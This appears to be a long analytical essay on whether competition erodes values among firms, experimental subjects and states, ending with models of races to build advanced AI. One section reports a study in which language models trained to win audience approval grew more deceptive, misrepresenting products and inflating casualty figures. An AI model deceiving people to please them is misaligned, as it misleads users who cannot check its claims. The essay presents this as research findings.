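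Whether Alexander's manufacturer could survive raising pay depends heavily on the size of the raise. Suppose wages make up 30% of his costs, his factory's productivity is average, and productivity in his industry follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the spread Syverson found. Raising pay by 10% would add 3% to his costs, which would hurt him about as much as falling from the 50th percentile of productivity to the 45th. Many factories survive there. Doubling pay would add 30%, which is like falling to about the 15th percentile. Some factories survive there too, but if Pager's employers are any guide, an owner with a serious disadvantage might have a good chance of lasting six years and a much poorer one of lasting thirty.

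## Whether competition makes people and firms behave worse

A firm whose values make it unprofitable can drop them instead of closing. People who do this often say that if they hadn't, someone else would have. Arms makers say this about selling to dictators, and doctors say it about prescribing too many opioids. Farmers say that if they stopped caging their animals, shoppers would buy cheaper imported meat from animals that had suffered more.

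### "Someone else will"

In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argue that this excuse assumes that suppliers care about the harm and judge their conduct by its consequences, and that their customers either gain from the misconduct or fail to see through it. They show that even if all this is true, more competition need not make suppliers behave worse.

Suppose a garage owner tests cars for exhaust fumes. A false pass is worth $20 to a driver whose car should fail, and giving one bothers the owner as much as losing $30. She could attract the driver with a false pass or with an honest test at a $20 discount. The discount bothers her less, so she stays honest, whether she has one rival or fifty. If a false pass bothered her only as much as losing $10, she would cheat, however many rivals she had.

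More competition has two effects here, and they cancel out. Drivers switch garages more readily, so honesty at a given price loses her more customers. But competition has also cut her profit on each test, so each lost customer matters less. In the general model, a supplier chooses a price and a moral standard *a*. Let *α* be the weight it puts on the public benefit *W*(*a*), *c*(*a*) its cost per unit and *φ*(*a*) what the standard costs the customer. Its best standard satisfies

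*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*),

and nothing in this equation depends on how many rivals it has.

The result requires suppliers to care about harm in proportion to how much of it they cause. A garage owner might instead think that cheating is wrong in itself, and value being honest at $5,000 a year however many cars she tests. If she tests 400 dirty cars a year, cheating saves her $8,000 in discounts, so she cheats. If new garages open and she tests only 200, cheating would save her only $4,000, so she stays honest. Competition that made each garage bigger could instead lead honest owners to cheat.

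Prices must also be free to move. Suppose the state fixes the price of a test, and each customer brings the owner $40 in profit, including later repairs. If she cheats, each dirty car is worth $40 minus her $30 of guilt, or $10. If she is honest, she loses some of the drivers of dirty cars to her rivals. If she minds only her own false passes, she does better by being honest as long as she loses fewer than 75% of these drivers. If she also minds the false passes that rivals give to the drivers she loses, the limit falls to 43%. Minding rivals' false passes therefore makes her more willing to cheat, because the drivers she loses get false passes anyway. With a fixed price, more rivals nearby can raise her losses above the limit and lead her to cheat. If drivers wanted honest tests, extra rivals would instead give her more reason to be honest.

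The other exception is closer to Alexander's clothing manufacturer. Suppose garages can set their own prices, but one rival has no scruples and competition has cut his profit to $5 a test. To compete with him while testing honestly, she would have to charge $20 less than he does and lose $15 on every test. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that when customers prefer lower standards and some suppliers are less scrupulous than others, intense competition brings everyone close to the standard of the least scrupulous. A single profit-seeking firm is enough to cause this in a market of charities. But competition has this effect only on suppliers' own scruples. If mechanics would accept $25 less per test to work at an honest garage, even the unscrupulous rival would make more money by testing honestly.

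### Mice and leprosy patients

In a famous experiment, Falk and Szech (2013, *Morals and Markets*) offered people money to let a mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone would let the mouse die for €10 or less. In another group, a buyer and a seller bargained over €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In that group, 72% of sellers accepted a price of €10 or less.

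Some people refused in every version. *Markets Tempt*, a personal web page, quotes figures showing that 22% of traders in the two-person market and 24% in a market with more people never traded. When people decided alone from a list of prices, 27% refused even €50.

Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction tends to lower moral values. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the results should be read the opposite way. They also objected that the "buyer" and "seller" had identical roles, so calling their bargaining a market was misleading.

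Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a more basic problem with Falk and Szech's comparison. In that experiment, people who decided alone did so once, while traders had ten rounds and were counted by the lowest price they would accept in any of them. Bartling and colleagues therefore tested both one round and ten rounds, each with and without bargaining. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many would take 10 francs or less.

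| | One round | Ten rounds, by lowest price | Ten rounds, by median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41% | 69% | 57% |
| Two people bargain | 42% | 75% | 57% |

Comparing a single decision with ten rounds of bargaining reproduces Falk and Szech's gap almost exactly, but bargaining makes no clear difference when the number of rounds is the same. Nearly 60% of the people who decided alone ten times changed their price at least once. The share of these people who would take 10 francs or less is 42% judged by their strictest round and 89% judged by their laxest. They may have felt that being good in one round entitled them to be greedy in another.

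Comparing individuals with pairs reveals little about competition, because a pair of bargainers has no rivals and either person can save the mouse or the surgery by refusing. Traders in Falk and Szech's larger market did have rivals, but about the same share never traded as in the two-person market. Dewatripont and Tirole discuss two later experiments that bear more directly on their theory. In a 2020 study by Falk and colleagues, the mouse had a chance of surviving only if all eight members of a group gave up €10. Many more people took the money than when each decided alone, as the "someone else will" argument predicts. In a 2015 study by Bartling and others, sellers set their own prices and chose between a clean product and a cheaper polluting one. More competition did not reduce people's concern for those harmed by the pollution. Both results fit the theory, since only the sellers in the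 second experiment could adjust their prices.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked independent research teams to design online tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organisers drew fifty at random, of which forty-five were ready in time, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to those forty-five, about 400 per design.

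In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and got 10 pence for each. Those in the competition group got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. The researchers measured how much people lied. In another design, people positioned sliders on a screen, sometimes competing for a £10 prize, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations, with a margin of error ranging from 0.027 to 0.144. This is a very small effect. If we randomly picked one person who had competed and one who had not, the one who had competed would behave worse about 52% of the time.

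The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Four designs produced strong evidence of harm and one produced strong evidence of a benefit.

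A team that ran just one of these designs could therefore expect a result anywhere between −0.48 and +0.31. Even with an unlimited number of participants, the range would only narrow to −0.42 to +0.25. By a standard conversion, Falk and Szech's gap between 46% and 72% is about 0.6 standard deviations, well outside what one such online test would be likely to find. Laboratory experiments can produce larger effects because conditions are better controlled, but the ten rounds probably explain most of the gap.

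Huber and colleagues found no clear sign that competition does more harm when misbehaving helps people win, as it did in 26 of the designs, but they had too few designs to rule this out. Three features of the designs together explained only about 6% of the spread: how participants could misbehave, whether they competed for money, and whether misbehaving helped them win. The experiments are weak evidence about a factory owner who fears bankruptcy, because they involved strangers, small sums and a few minutes online, and nobody's job depended on the outcome.

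### Exhaust tests

Vehicle emissions testing in New York State closely resembles the garage example. The state licenses private garages to do the tests and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Garages had good reason to please drivers, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and repairs brought in far more money than tests.

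Each extra garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for the car's model, age and mileage and for the area. About 7% of cars failed, so with one more rival nearby, roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The effect grew with each rival up to the sixth. New garages were especially lenient, perhaps because they couldn't attract drivers with a lower price.

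Garages that are close together might also learn tricks from each other without competing. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. These garages did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours, and their pass rates were, if anything, lower.

The effect of each rival is small compared with the amount of cheating that seems to happen anyway. Earlier studies, mostly of an older test that was easier to fake, estimated that garages passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. A garage with no rival nearby can still please its customers by cheating, and drivers can go to a garage farther away.

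### Injuries and good works

In *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health*, McManus and Schaur (2014) tracked injuries at individual US plants between 1996 and 2007, as competition from Chinese imports surged. Imports in the average industry grew by 128% over five years. This added about 13 percentage points to the growth of injury rates at the smallest tenth of plants and about 10 at the median plant, but had no clear effect at the largest. McManus and Schaur estimate that import competition caused 62,000 to 90,000 injuries and illnesses a year from 2001 to 2007, about 7% of all cases in manufacturing.

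One explanation for why injuries rise with import competition is that much of an injury's cost comes in later years, when the firm may have closed. Suppose an injury costs a factory $10,000 a year at first, through higher insurance premiums and lost business, and this cost fades by 20% a year. With interest at 5% and a 5% yearly chance of closing, the injury costs the factory about $10,000/(0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05), or $33,000. If imports raise the chance of closing to 25%, the cost falls to $20,000, and the manager has less reason to spend time on safety rather than output. Players in repeated games were also more likely to cheat when they were less likely to meet again. A research summary from Temple University (2025) describes a simpler explanation by Mao and colleagues, in which firms that lose sales have less money for safety equipment and training.

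In *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, Lai, Lu and Ng (2022) compared whole industries and found that those facing more import competition had lower injury rates and a larger proportion of safe jobs. In a 2019 version of the paper, Lai and colleagues attributed about 12% of the improvement in manufacturing safety to imports.

Both findings could be right. Suppose an industry has 100 foundry workers, of whom 10 are injured each year, and 100 assembly workers, of whom 2 are. Its injury rate is 6%. If imports close half the foundries, and managers at the remaining plants let injury rates rise by a tenth, the industry's rate falls to about 5.1%, although everyone who still works there is in more danger. The plants McManus and Schaur studied became more dangerous through adaptation, while the industries may have become safer through selection. Some of the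 danger may also have moved to the countries that took over the work.

Import competition seems to have made some companies behave better. In *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Flammer (2015) compared companies in industries where the US made large cuts to import tariffs between 1992 and 2005 with companies in other industries, before and after the cuts. Companies that lost protection did more in the name of social responsibility, which she interprets as a way to stand out from foreign rivals. In *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Ding, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that companies across 48 countries also increased such activities when competition laws became stronger between 2002 and 2015, especially where social norms favoured treating others fairly.

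Data on corporate responsibility mostly cover large companies, whereas injuries rose most at small plants. The data also tend to reflect what outsiders can see. A company can publicise a donation or a recycling scheme, but its customers will rarely find out that a supervisor has stopped checking the machine guards. The same company could therefore donate more while doing less to keep its workers safe.

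### Language models that learn to please an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when language models learn to win over an audience. Its title alludes to Alexander's essay. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The model being trained wrote two versions of each text. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, picked the version they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

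The table shows the results of the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50%. Misconduct means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Gain, in percentage points | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
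| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became less honest even though they were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, another raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist language in campaign statements rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. The gains also seem to hold for real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

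The headline percentages sound more dramatic than the figures in the table. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, which was about three more posts in every hundred, while Llama's fell by 29% on the same task. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Llama's own disinformation rose by 26% in the election task, so this mismatch doesn't change the overall picture.

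It is less clear that competition caused the dishonesty. Two messages competed for each audience's approval, but both came from the same model, and no rival learned to respond. Nobody ran out of money or lost customers for good. A company with no rivals could train a model the same way to write more persuasive advertisements. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading while winning hardly any more customers, so some of the change may come from the training itself. A comparison with models trained on messages picked at random would help separate the effect of competition from the effect of training.

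The simulated customers also had no way to catch a lie, because they saw only the two pitches. None of them received a watch case, found that it wasn't silicone and left a bad review. El and Zou's experiment is therefore good evidence that a model may become less truthful when it learns to please people who can't check its statements. A model trained in a market where customers return and share their experiences might learn something else.

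### What buyers can see and want

Whether competition protects or erodes a value depends largely on whether buyers can see it and want it. One critic made this point against Dafoe's argument about value erosion, saying that buyers often pay extra for safe cars and baby products and that companies advertise how safe these are. Even when carmakers neglected safety, they were often giving buyers what they wanted. Ford once offered seat belts as a $27 option, and only 2% of its buyers took it.

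Dafoe answered that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than of the customer. He suggested using "safety" to mean only the part of it that doesn't help anyone win. This makes his claim much harder to dispute but also narrower, because it leaves out every kind of safety that customers will pay for. The critic agreed that we should expect competition to make AI less safe, because much of the risk falls on people who are neither developers nor customers.

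Dafoe added that competition can do damage even when competitors endanger only themselves. In a close contest, a little more effort can decide who wins, so a competitor may knowingly accept more danger to keep up. Customers don't protect competitors from this pressure unless they prefer to buy from someone who refuses the danger.

Reducing competition does not solve the problem when buyers gain from the harm. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied three German carmakers that colluded to make their emission controls less effective. Acting together lowered the penalties they could expect. The companies and their buyers both gained, but the extra pollution left society between €0.73 billion and €2.51 billion worse off.

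The remedy therefore depends on whether buyers lack information. If they want the truth about a watch case but can't check it, honest reviews would make lying less profitable, and competition would start to favour accuracy. Drivers already know what they are getting from an exhaust test, and they like it. Publishing each garage's pass rate would mainly help owners of dirty cars find the most lenient one, so New York relies on inspectors. In 2010 they carried out nearly 7,000 audits, and the state revoked the licences of 66 garages and suspended those of 109 more.

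## Arms races between states

No higher authority can order a state to stop arming. Political scientists call this lack of a common ruler anarchy. A country that fears its neighbour has to pay for its own protection, with money that would otherwise go to schools, pensions or private spending. Models of such rivalries differ on how much a country gives up, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

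### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the pair that became famous, in which *x* and *y* are the arms of two hostile countries:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

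The first country arms faster the more arms the second one has, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. The term *ax* represents fatigue. Arms are a burden on everything else, so the more a country has, the more reluctant it is to add to them. The constant *g* is the first country's grievance, which makes it arm even against a defenceless neighbour. The corresponding constants for the second country are *l*, *b* and *h*. All of a country's other values enter the model only through *a* or *b*.

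If the second country's arms stay fixed, the first stops building when *ax* = *ky* + *g*. Each extra unit the second country holds therefore leads the first to add *k*/*a* units eventually. The second country answers each of those with *l*/*b* units, so its original unit leads it to add *kl*/(*ab*) more. If *ab* exceeds *kl*, each round of replies is smaller than the last and both countries' arms settle at stable levels.

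*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, gets the same condition by algebra. Any gap between the countries' arms and the balance point changes at rates *λ* that solve

*λ*² + (*a* + *b*)*λ* + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0.

The two solutions add up to −(*a* + *b*) and multiply to *ab* − *kl*. The gap closes when both are negative, which requires *ab* to be larger than *kl*.

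If two identical countries have *g* = *h* = 1, *a* = *b* = 0.5 and *k* = *l* = 0.3, their arms stop changing when 0.3*x* − 0.5*x* + 1 = 0, which gives 5 units each. If *k* and *l* are 0.6 instead, each country's arms grow without limit at a rate of 0.1*x* + 1. Starting from zero, each country has 17 units after ten years and 64 after twenty.

No state can increase its arms spending without limit. If *x* is yearly spending on arms and the country produces 100 units a year, arms would take up its whole output after 24 years and exceed it after 25. The model allows this because it has no budget constraint and each unit of arms adds the same amount of fatigue. If fatigue were instead 0.5*x* divided by the share of output left for everything else, it would rise steeply as that share shrank. With the same *k* = *l* = 0.6, arms would then settle at about 22 units, so the runaway race resulted from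 assuming that fatigue rises in proportion to arms.

Richardson also tried a version in which countries react to the gap between their arms, *y* − *x*, instead of to the rival's total. Two identical countries then have no gap to react to, and with the numbers that had produced the runaway race, they settle at 2 units each. This version settles whatever the numbers. Richardson rejected it because arms races do occur. That was a fair reason, but it means he chose his equations partly because they can produce a runaway race.

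He tested them on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four countries' defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the total, the four points lay almost on a straight line. Its slope implies that *k* exceeded *a* by about 0.73 per year, so spending above a base of £195 million would double roughly every year. Had that trend continued, the four countries would have spent more than £15 billion in 1920, more than their entire economic output.

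Four points can't show why budgets rose, because, as Smith notes, the same curve could come from arms lobbies inside each country or from both sides reacting to a third party. Later researchers found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan appeared to fit one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both went nuclear. Richardson also thought that a runaway race could end in war. *Military Spending and War*, which uses 75 years of data from many countries, finds that higher spending has no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and slightly lowers it in the long run, though it makes the wars that do happen bloodier.

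### States that can choose

Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) instead models two states that repeatedly choose how to split their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake, and whether to attack. Powell found conditions under which a peaceful balance exists, with each side armed well enough that the other has nothing to gain from war.

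A simplified example shows what such a balance requires. Two equal states each produce 100 units a year, and deterring an attack takes *x* of them, so peace leaves each state 100 − *x*. If they fight, each has an even chance of gaining both countries and no longer needing to arm, but the war permanently destroys a fifth of their combined output. The winner gets 160 a year and the loser nothing, so fighting is worth 80 on average. Peace is better as long as *x* is below 20. If deterrence took 25, peace would be worth only 75, and a state that cared only about its average consumption would attack. A state that dreaded losing everything would accept a higher *x* before attacking.

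*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) describes the same turning point in a fuller model. As technology shifts the advantage from defence to attack, states have to spend a growing share of their resources on arms to keep the peace, which leaves them increasingly worse off. Eventually the only equilibrium is war. In models like these, peacetime arming can't use up everything a state has, because fighting becomes the better option before that.

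Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, argued that every existing model lacked some basic part of an arms race. Countries in Richardson's model make no choices, players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can't use their weapons, and states in Powell's model keep no arms from one round to the next. In Fearon's own model, a state can build one unit of arms a year, keeps what it has built, and can attack whenever it likes. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times the defender's arms. If conquest is valuable enough and the states are patient, both stop building once neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none.

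They reach that point at the first whole number of units above 1/(*m* − 1). If an attacker needs twice the defender's arms, each state stops at 2 units. If it needs 1.5 times as many, each stops at 3, and if it needs 1.1 times as many, each stops at 11. As the necessary lead shrinks to zero, the race becomes permanent. Even then, each state buys only one unit a year, and Fearon assumes that a unit costs less than a year's income. His model therefore rules out from the start that a state spends all its income on arms, just as Richardson's left out any budget limit.

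Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, adds that arms help a state get its way in disputes short of war, so rivals can gain by agreeing to limit them. But if they cut too far, one of them would do better to attack, so even two friendly states may keep armies that neither wants.

### Fighting over butter and fighting over land

Other models leave out the decision to attack and describe how much effort goes into making things and how much into taking them. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) presents a simple version in which two countries divide their resources between guns and butter. All the butter then goes into a common pot, which they split by the contest formula, where *r* again measures decisiveness.

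Suppose each country has resources *R* and turns *G* of them into guns and the rest into butter. One more gun wins a country *r*(*R* − *G*)/(2*G*) units of butter. It loses only half a unit, because it would have kept just half of the butter it gave up making. The gain equals the loss when each country puts a share *r*/(1 + *r*) of its resources into guns. That share is half at *r* = 1 and 90% at *r* = 9, but it never reaches 100%, because the prize is the butter itself, which shrinks as the two countries arm. In the earlier budget example, the prize had a fixed value, so a big enough prize could absorb the whole budget.

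Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, had reached a harsher conclusion with a model in which rivals fight over resources such as land, which they can use to support soldiers and take more land. Suppose two states devote the same share of their resources to their armies, and luck gives one of them 60% of the land. Its army is then one and a half times as large as the other's. If *r*, the decisiveness of fighting, is 0.5, that state keeps only 55% of the land, then 53% in the next round, so its lead fades. If *r* is 2, its share grows to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. A balance can last only if *r* is low enough (below 1 in this example) and fighting leaves both sides with enough income to survive.

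In the simplest version of this model, two equal states each put *r*/(2 − *r*) of their resources into fighting. The table compares this share with those in Skaperdas's version.

| Decisiveness *r* | Share spent on guns when rivals fight over butter | Share when rivals fight over land |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 82% |
| 2 | 67% | no lasting balance |

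As *r* approaches 1, the share in the last column approaches 100%. If people need 30% of their country's resources to stay alive, the balance collapses once *r* passes about 0.82. Hirshleifer expects that either nobody will then be able to hold territory or someone will end up ruling everyone. A single ruler would end the contest that was crowding out other values, though people might not like how the ruler treated those values.

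Hirshleifer treats each state as a single decision-maker. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, models groups whose members decide separately how hard to fight, and finds the opposite result, that the balance survives even when *r* is above 1. Each soldier bears the full burden of his own effort but shares the winnings with everyone else, so he has reason to hold back. Selfishness within each country can therefore limit the destruction caused by rivalry between countries.

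### How much states spend

The world spent 2.5% of its output on armed forces in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. The table's 2025 figures come from SIPRI, its Second World War figures from the economic historian Mark Harrison's *The Economics of World War II* (1998), and its rounded American figures for the Cold War from US budget records.

| Country and year | Military share of output |
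|---|---|
| China, 2025 | 1.7% |
| United States, 2025 | 3.1% |
| United States, 1986 | 6% |
| Russia, 2025 | 7.5% |
| United States, 1968 | 9% |
| United States, 1953 | 14% |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 40% |
| United States, 1944 | 42% |
| Britain, 1943 | 55% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 61% |
| Germany, 1943 | 70% |
| Japan, 1944 | 76% |

Western estimates of the share of Soviet output spent on the military in the 1980s vary, but many are close to 15%. So although each side in the Cold War was armed to destroy the other, both mostly kept at least five sixths of their output for other things.

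Skaperdas's formula fits peacetime badly. Equal rivals would spend 2.5% of their resources on guns only if *r* were about 0.026, which would make armies nearly useless. More likely, a state at peace doesn't expect to lose all its butter. Suppose only a fraction *q* of each country's output is at risk. At *r* = 1, each country then puts *q*/2 into guns. A country with 5% of its output at risk spends 2.5%, and one with 80% at risk spends 40%.

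Ukraine's share was 3.7% in 2016, when the country was already fighting Russian-backed forces in the east. The share rose about tenfold after Russia tried to take all of Ukraine. All the other countries in the table with shares above a third were also in a war that could have ended in their occupation or in the defeat of their main allies.

Military spending seems to reach a third or more of a country's resources when the country could lose nearly everything and further spending still affects whether it does. In Ukraine, more shells and drones can decide who holds a town next month. High stakes alone can't explain so large a share, because the Cold War rivals also stood to lose everything. But once each had enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, another thousand tanks would have done little to change what an attacker could expect.

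A country's military spending can overstate what its own people gave up, because foreigners may cover part of it. Ukraine spent $84.1 billion on its military in 2025 and received $52.2 billion from its partners to support its state budget, equal to about a quarter of its output. If all of that aid had gone to the military, Ukrainians themselves would have covered military spending equal to about 15% of output. The 1943 percentages for Britain and Germany also overstate what their people gave up, because Britain had American aid and Germany was taking supplies from the countries it had occupied.

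In other ways the percentages understate the sacrifice. They leave out the dead, the lost freedom of conscripts and the presidential election that Ukraine postponed in 2024. In 1944 Japan had a quarter of its output left after military spending, and much of that went to keeping people alive. A country can therefore lose nearly all its art and leisure well before military spending reaches 100% of output.

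Smaller increases tend to come out of particular budgets. In a study on the Independent Institute's website, the economist Robert Higgs distinguishes build-ups that reduce private spending ("butter") from those that reduce civilian government spending ("roads"). Britain recently did the latter, cutting foreign aid to pay for a larger military budget, according to SIPRI. Russia's civilian budget for social policy has shrunk steadily since 2022.

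Higgs also counts three American military build-ups during the Cold War, in 1950–53, 1965–68 and 1978–87, each followed by a cut-back. Military spending fell far more steeply after the Second World War, to less than 4% of American output by 1948, the year Britain founded its National Health Service. Countries that had put half their output into the war returned to other priorities within three years of winning it, much as the postponement view predicts.

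### Do rivals become alike?

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition makes states resemble each other. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other great powers copied its general staff and its conscription system. Waltz thought that states that fail to copy what works endanger themselves, and that other states see this and conform. If he is right, a value that weakens a state should disappear from all the serious competitors.

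The spending figures give only weak support to Waltz's claim. Most European members of NATO spend a larger share of their output on their militaries than they did in 2016, but the increases have varied so much that their shares are now further apart. Denmark spent 1.2% and Germany 1.1% in 2016, but in 2025 Denmark spent 3.3% and Germany 2.3%. China, which the United States regards as its main rival, spends a share little more than half that of the United States. Waltz was writing mainly about how states fight and negotiate, and two countries with identical staff colleges can still differ over religion, health care or how they treat prisoners.

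Rivals may also have reasons to arm unequally. Suppose that in Skaperdas's model *r* = 1 and two countries have equal resources, but one makes four times as much butter from each unit. That country gives up more butter for each gun, so it puts only 42% of its resources into guns, while the less productive country puts in 83%. The less productive country then gets two thirds of all the butter. Skaperdas warns against taking this result too literally, since it weakens in more general versions of the model, but there are historical examples, such as the steppe peoples who conquered richer neighbours.

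Rivalry can even give a ruler a reason to be generous. In *Butter and Guns* (Grossman and Mendoza, 2001), rulers compete for subjects as well as for land. A ruler who pays people less than they add to production loses them to a rival, so subjects, including soldiers, receive the full value of their work, but only while they can leave.

### How often states die

Waltz accepted that selection among states is slow. He remarked that few states die while many firms do, and bet that countries such as the United States, the Soviet Union and Uganda were more likely to exist in a hundred years than companies such as Ford, IBM and Shell, although the Soviet Union dissolved twelve years later.

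In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the roughly two hundred states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, about a third died, around three quarters of them violently. A state died about once every three years before 1945, but violent deaths almost ceased afterward. South Vietnam fell in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but held it for only seven months.

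With around 60 states at a time, one death every three years is a risk of about half a percent a year for each state. The firms in Pager's study that didn't discriminate closed at about 3% a year, six times that rate. If states that spent freely on other values had died twice as often as those that didn't, their numbers would have halved relative to the others about every two centuries before 1945. At the rate since 1945, with two violent deaths in eighty years among some 150 states, the same halving would take around six thousand years.

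Selection may have been stronger earlier. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. The number fell by only about 0.75% a year on average, but that added up to a 95% decline over four centuries. Some of the units joined others by marriage or treaty rather than conquest.

But selection removes a value only if the states that hold it are more likely to disappear than others. Fazal found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to disappear, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. Giving up its schools or festivals wouldn't make a state less of a buffer. In such cases, states are conquered because of their location, and any values they lose are lost by accident.

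Fazal attributes much of the decline after 1945 to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted. If that is right, states achieved some of the coordination Alexander hoped for, and did so without a world government. Nuclear weapons and trade may also explain part of the decline. Whatever the cause, states' protection from conquest could weaken, and Russia's attempt to conquer Ukraine is the most serious challenge to it in decades.

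Because so few states die, most of the similarity among modern states must come from adaptation. Governments see what happens to other states and change course, which can take a few years instead of centuries. They also remember past conquests. Prussia, Austria and Russia ended the Polish state in 1795, and Germany and the Soviet Union did so again in 1939. Both times Poland came back with its language and its church. In 2025 it spent 4.5% of its GDP on its military, the largest share in NATO.

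## Races to build advanced AI

In most arms races, a side that builds more weapons hopes to make itself safer at its rival's expense, but a developer that rushes to build advanced AI may endanger everyone, including itself. Researchers therefore model how much safety developers will give up in these races even though a disaster would also destroy whatever they hoped to win.

### Racing to the precipice

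*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which *n* teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between zero and *µ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The larger *µ* is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on taking risks.

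Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who succeeds if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when

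*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams take half of the possible precautions and five take a fifth.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* = 2, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
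|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk here because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must do the same. If everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ, it takes precautions of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. If the top two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions. Otherwise, teams mostly give up only some safety, but when *µ* is close to zero, they take almost no precautions.

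How many precautions teams take depends heavily on *e*. A company that cares only about its own profits may earn nothing whether a rival succeeds or a disaster happens, in which case its *e* is 1. Someone who values their own company's success at 100, a rival's safe success at 90 and a disaster at 0 has an *e* of 0.1. With *µ* = 1 and no information, five teams of such people would take full precautions, compared with a fifth of full precautions if their *e* were 1.

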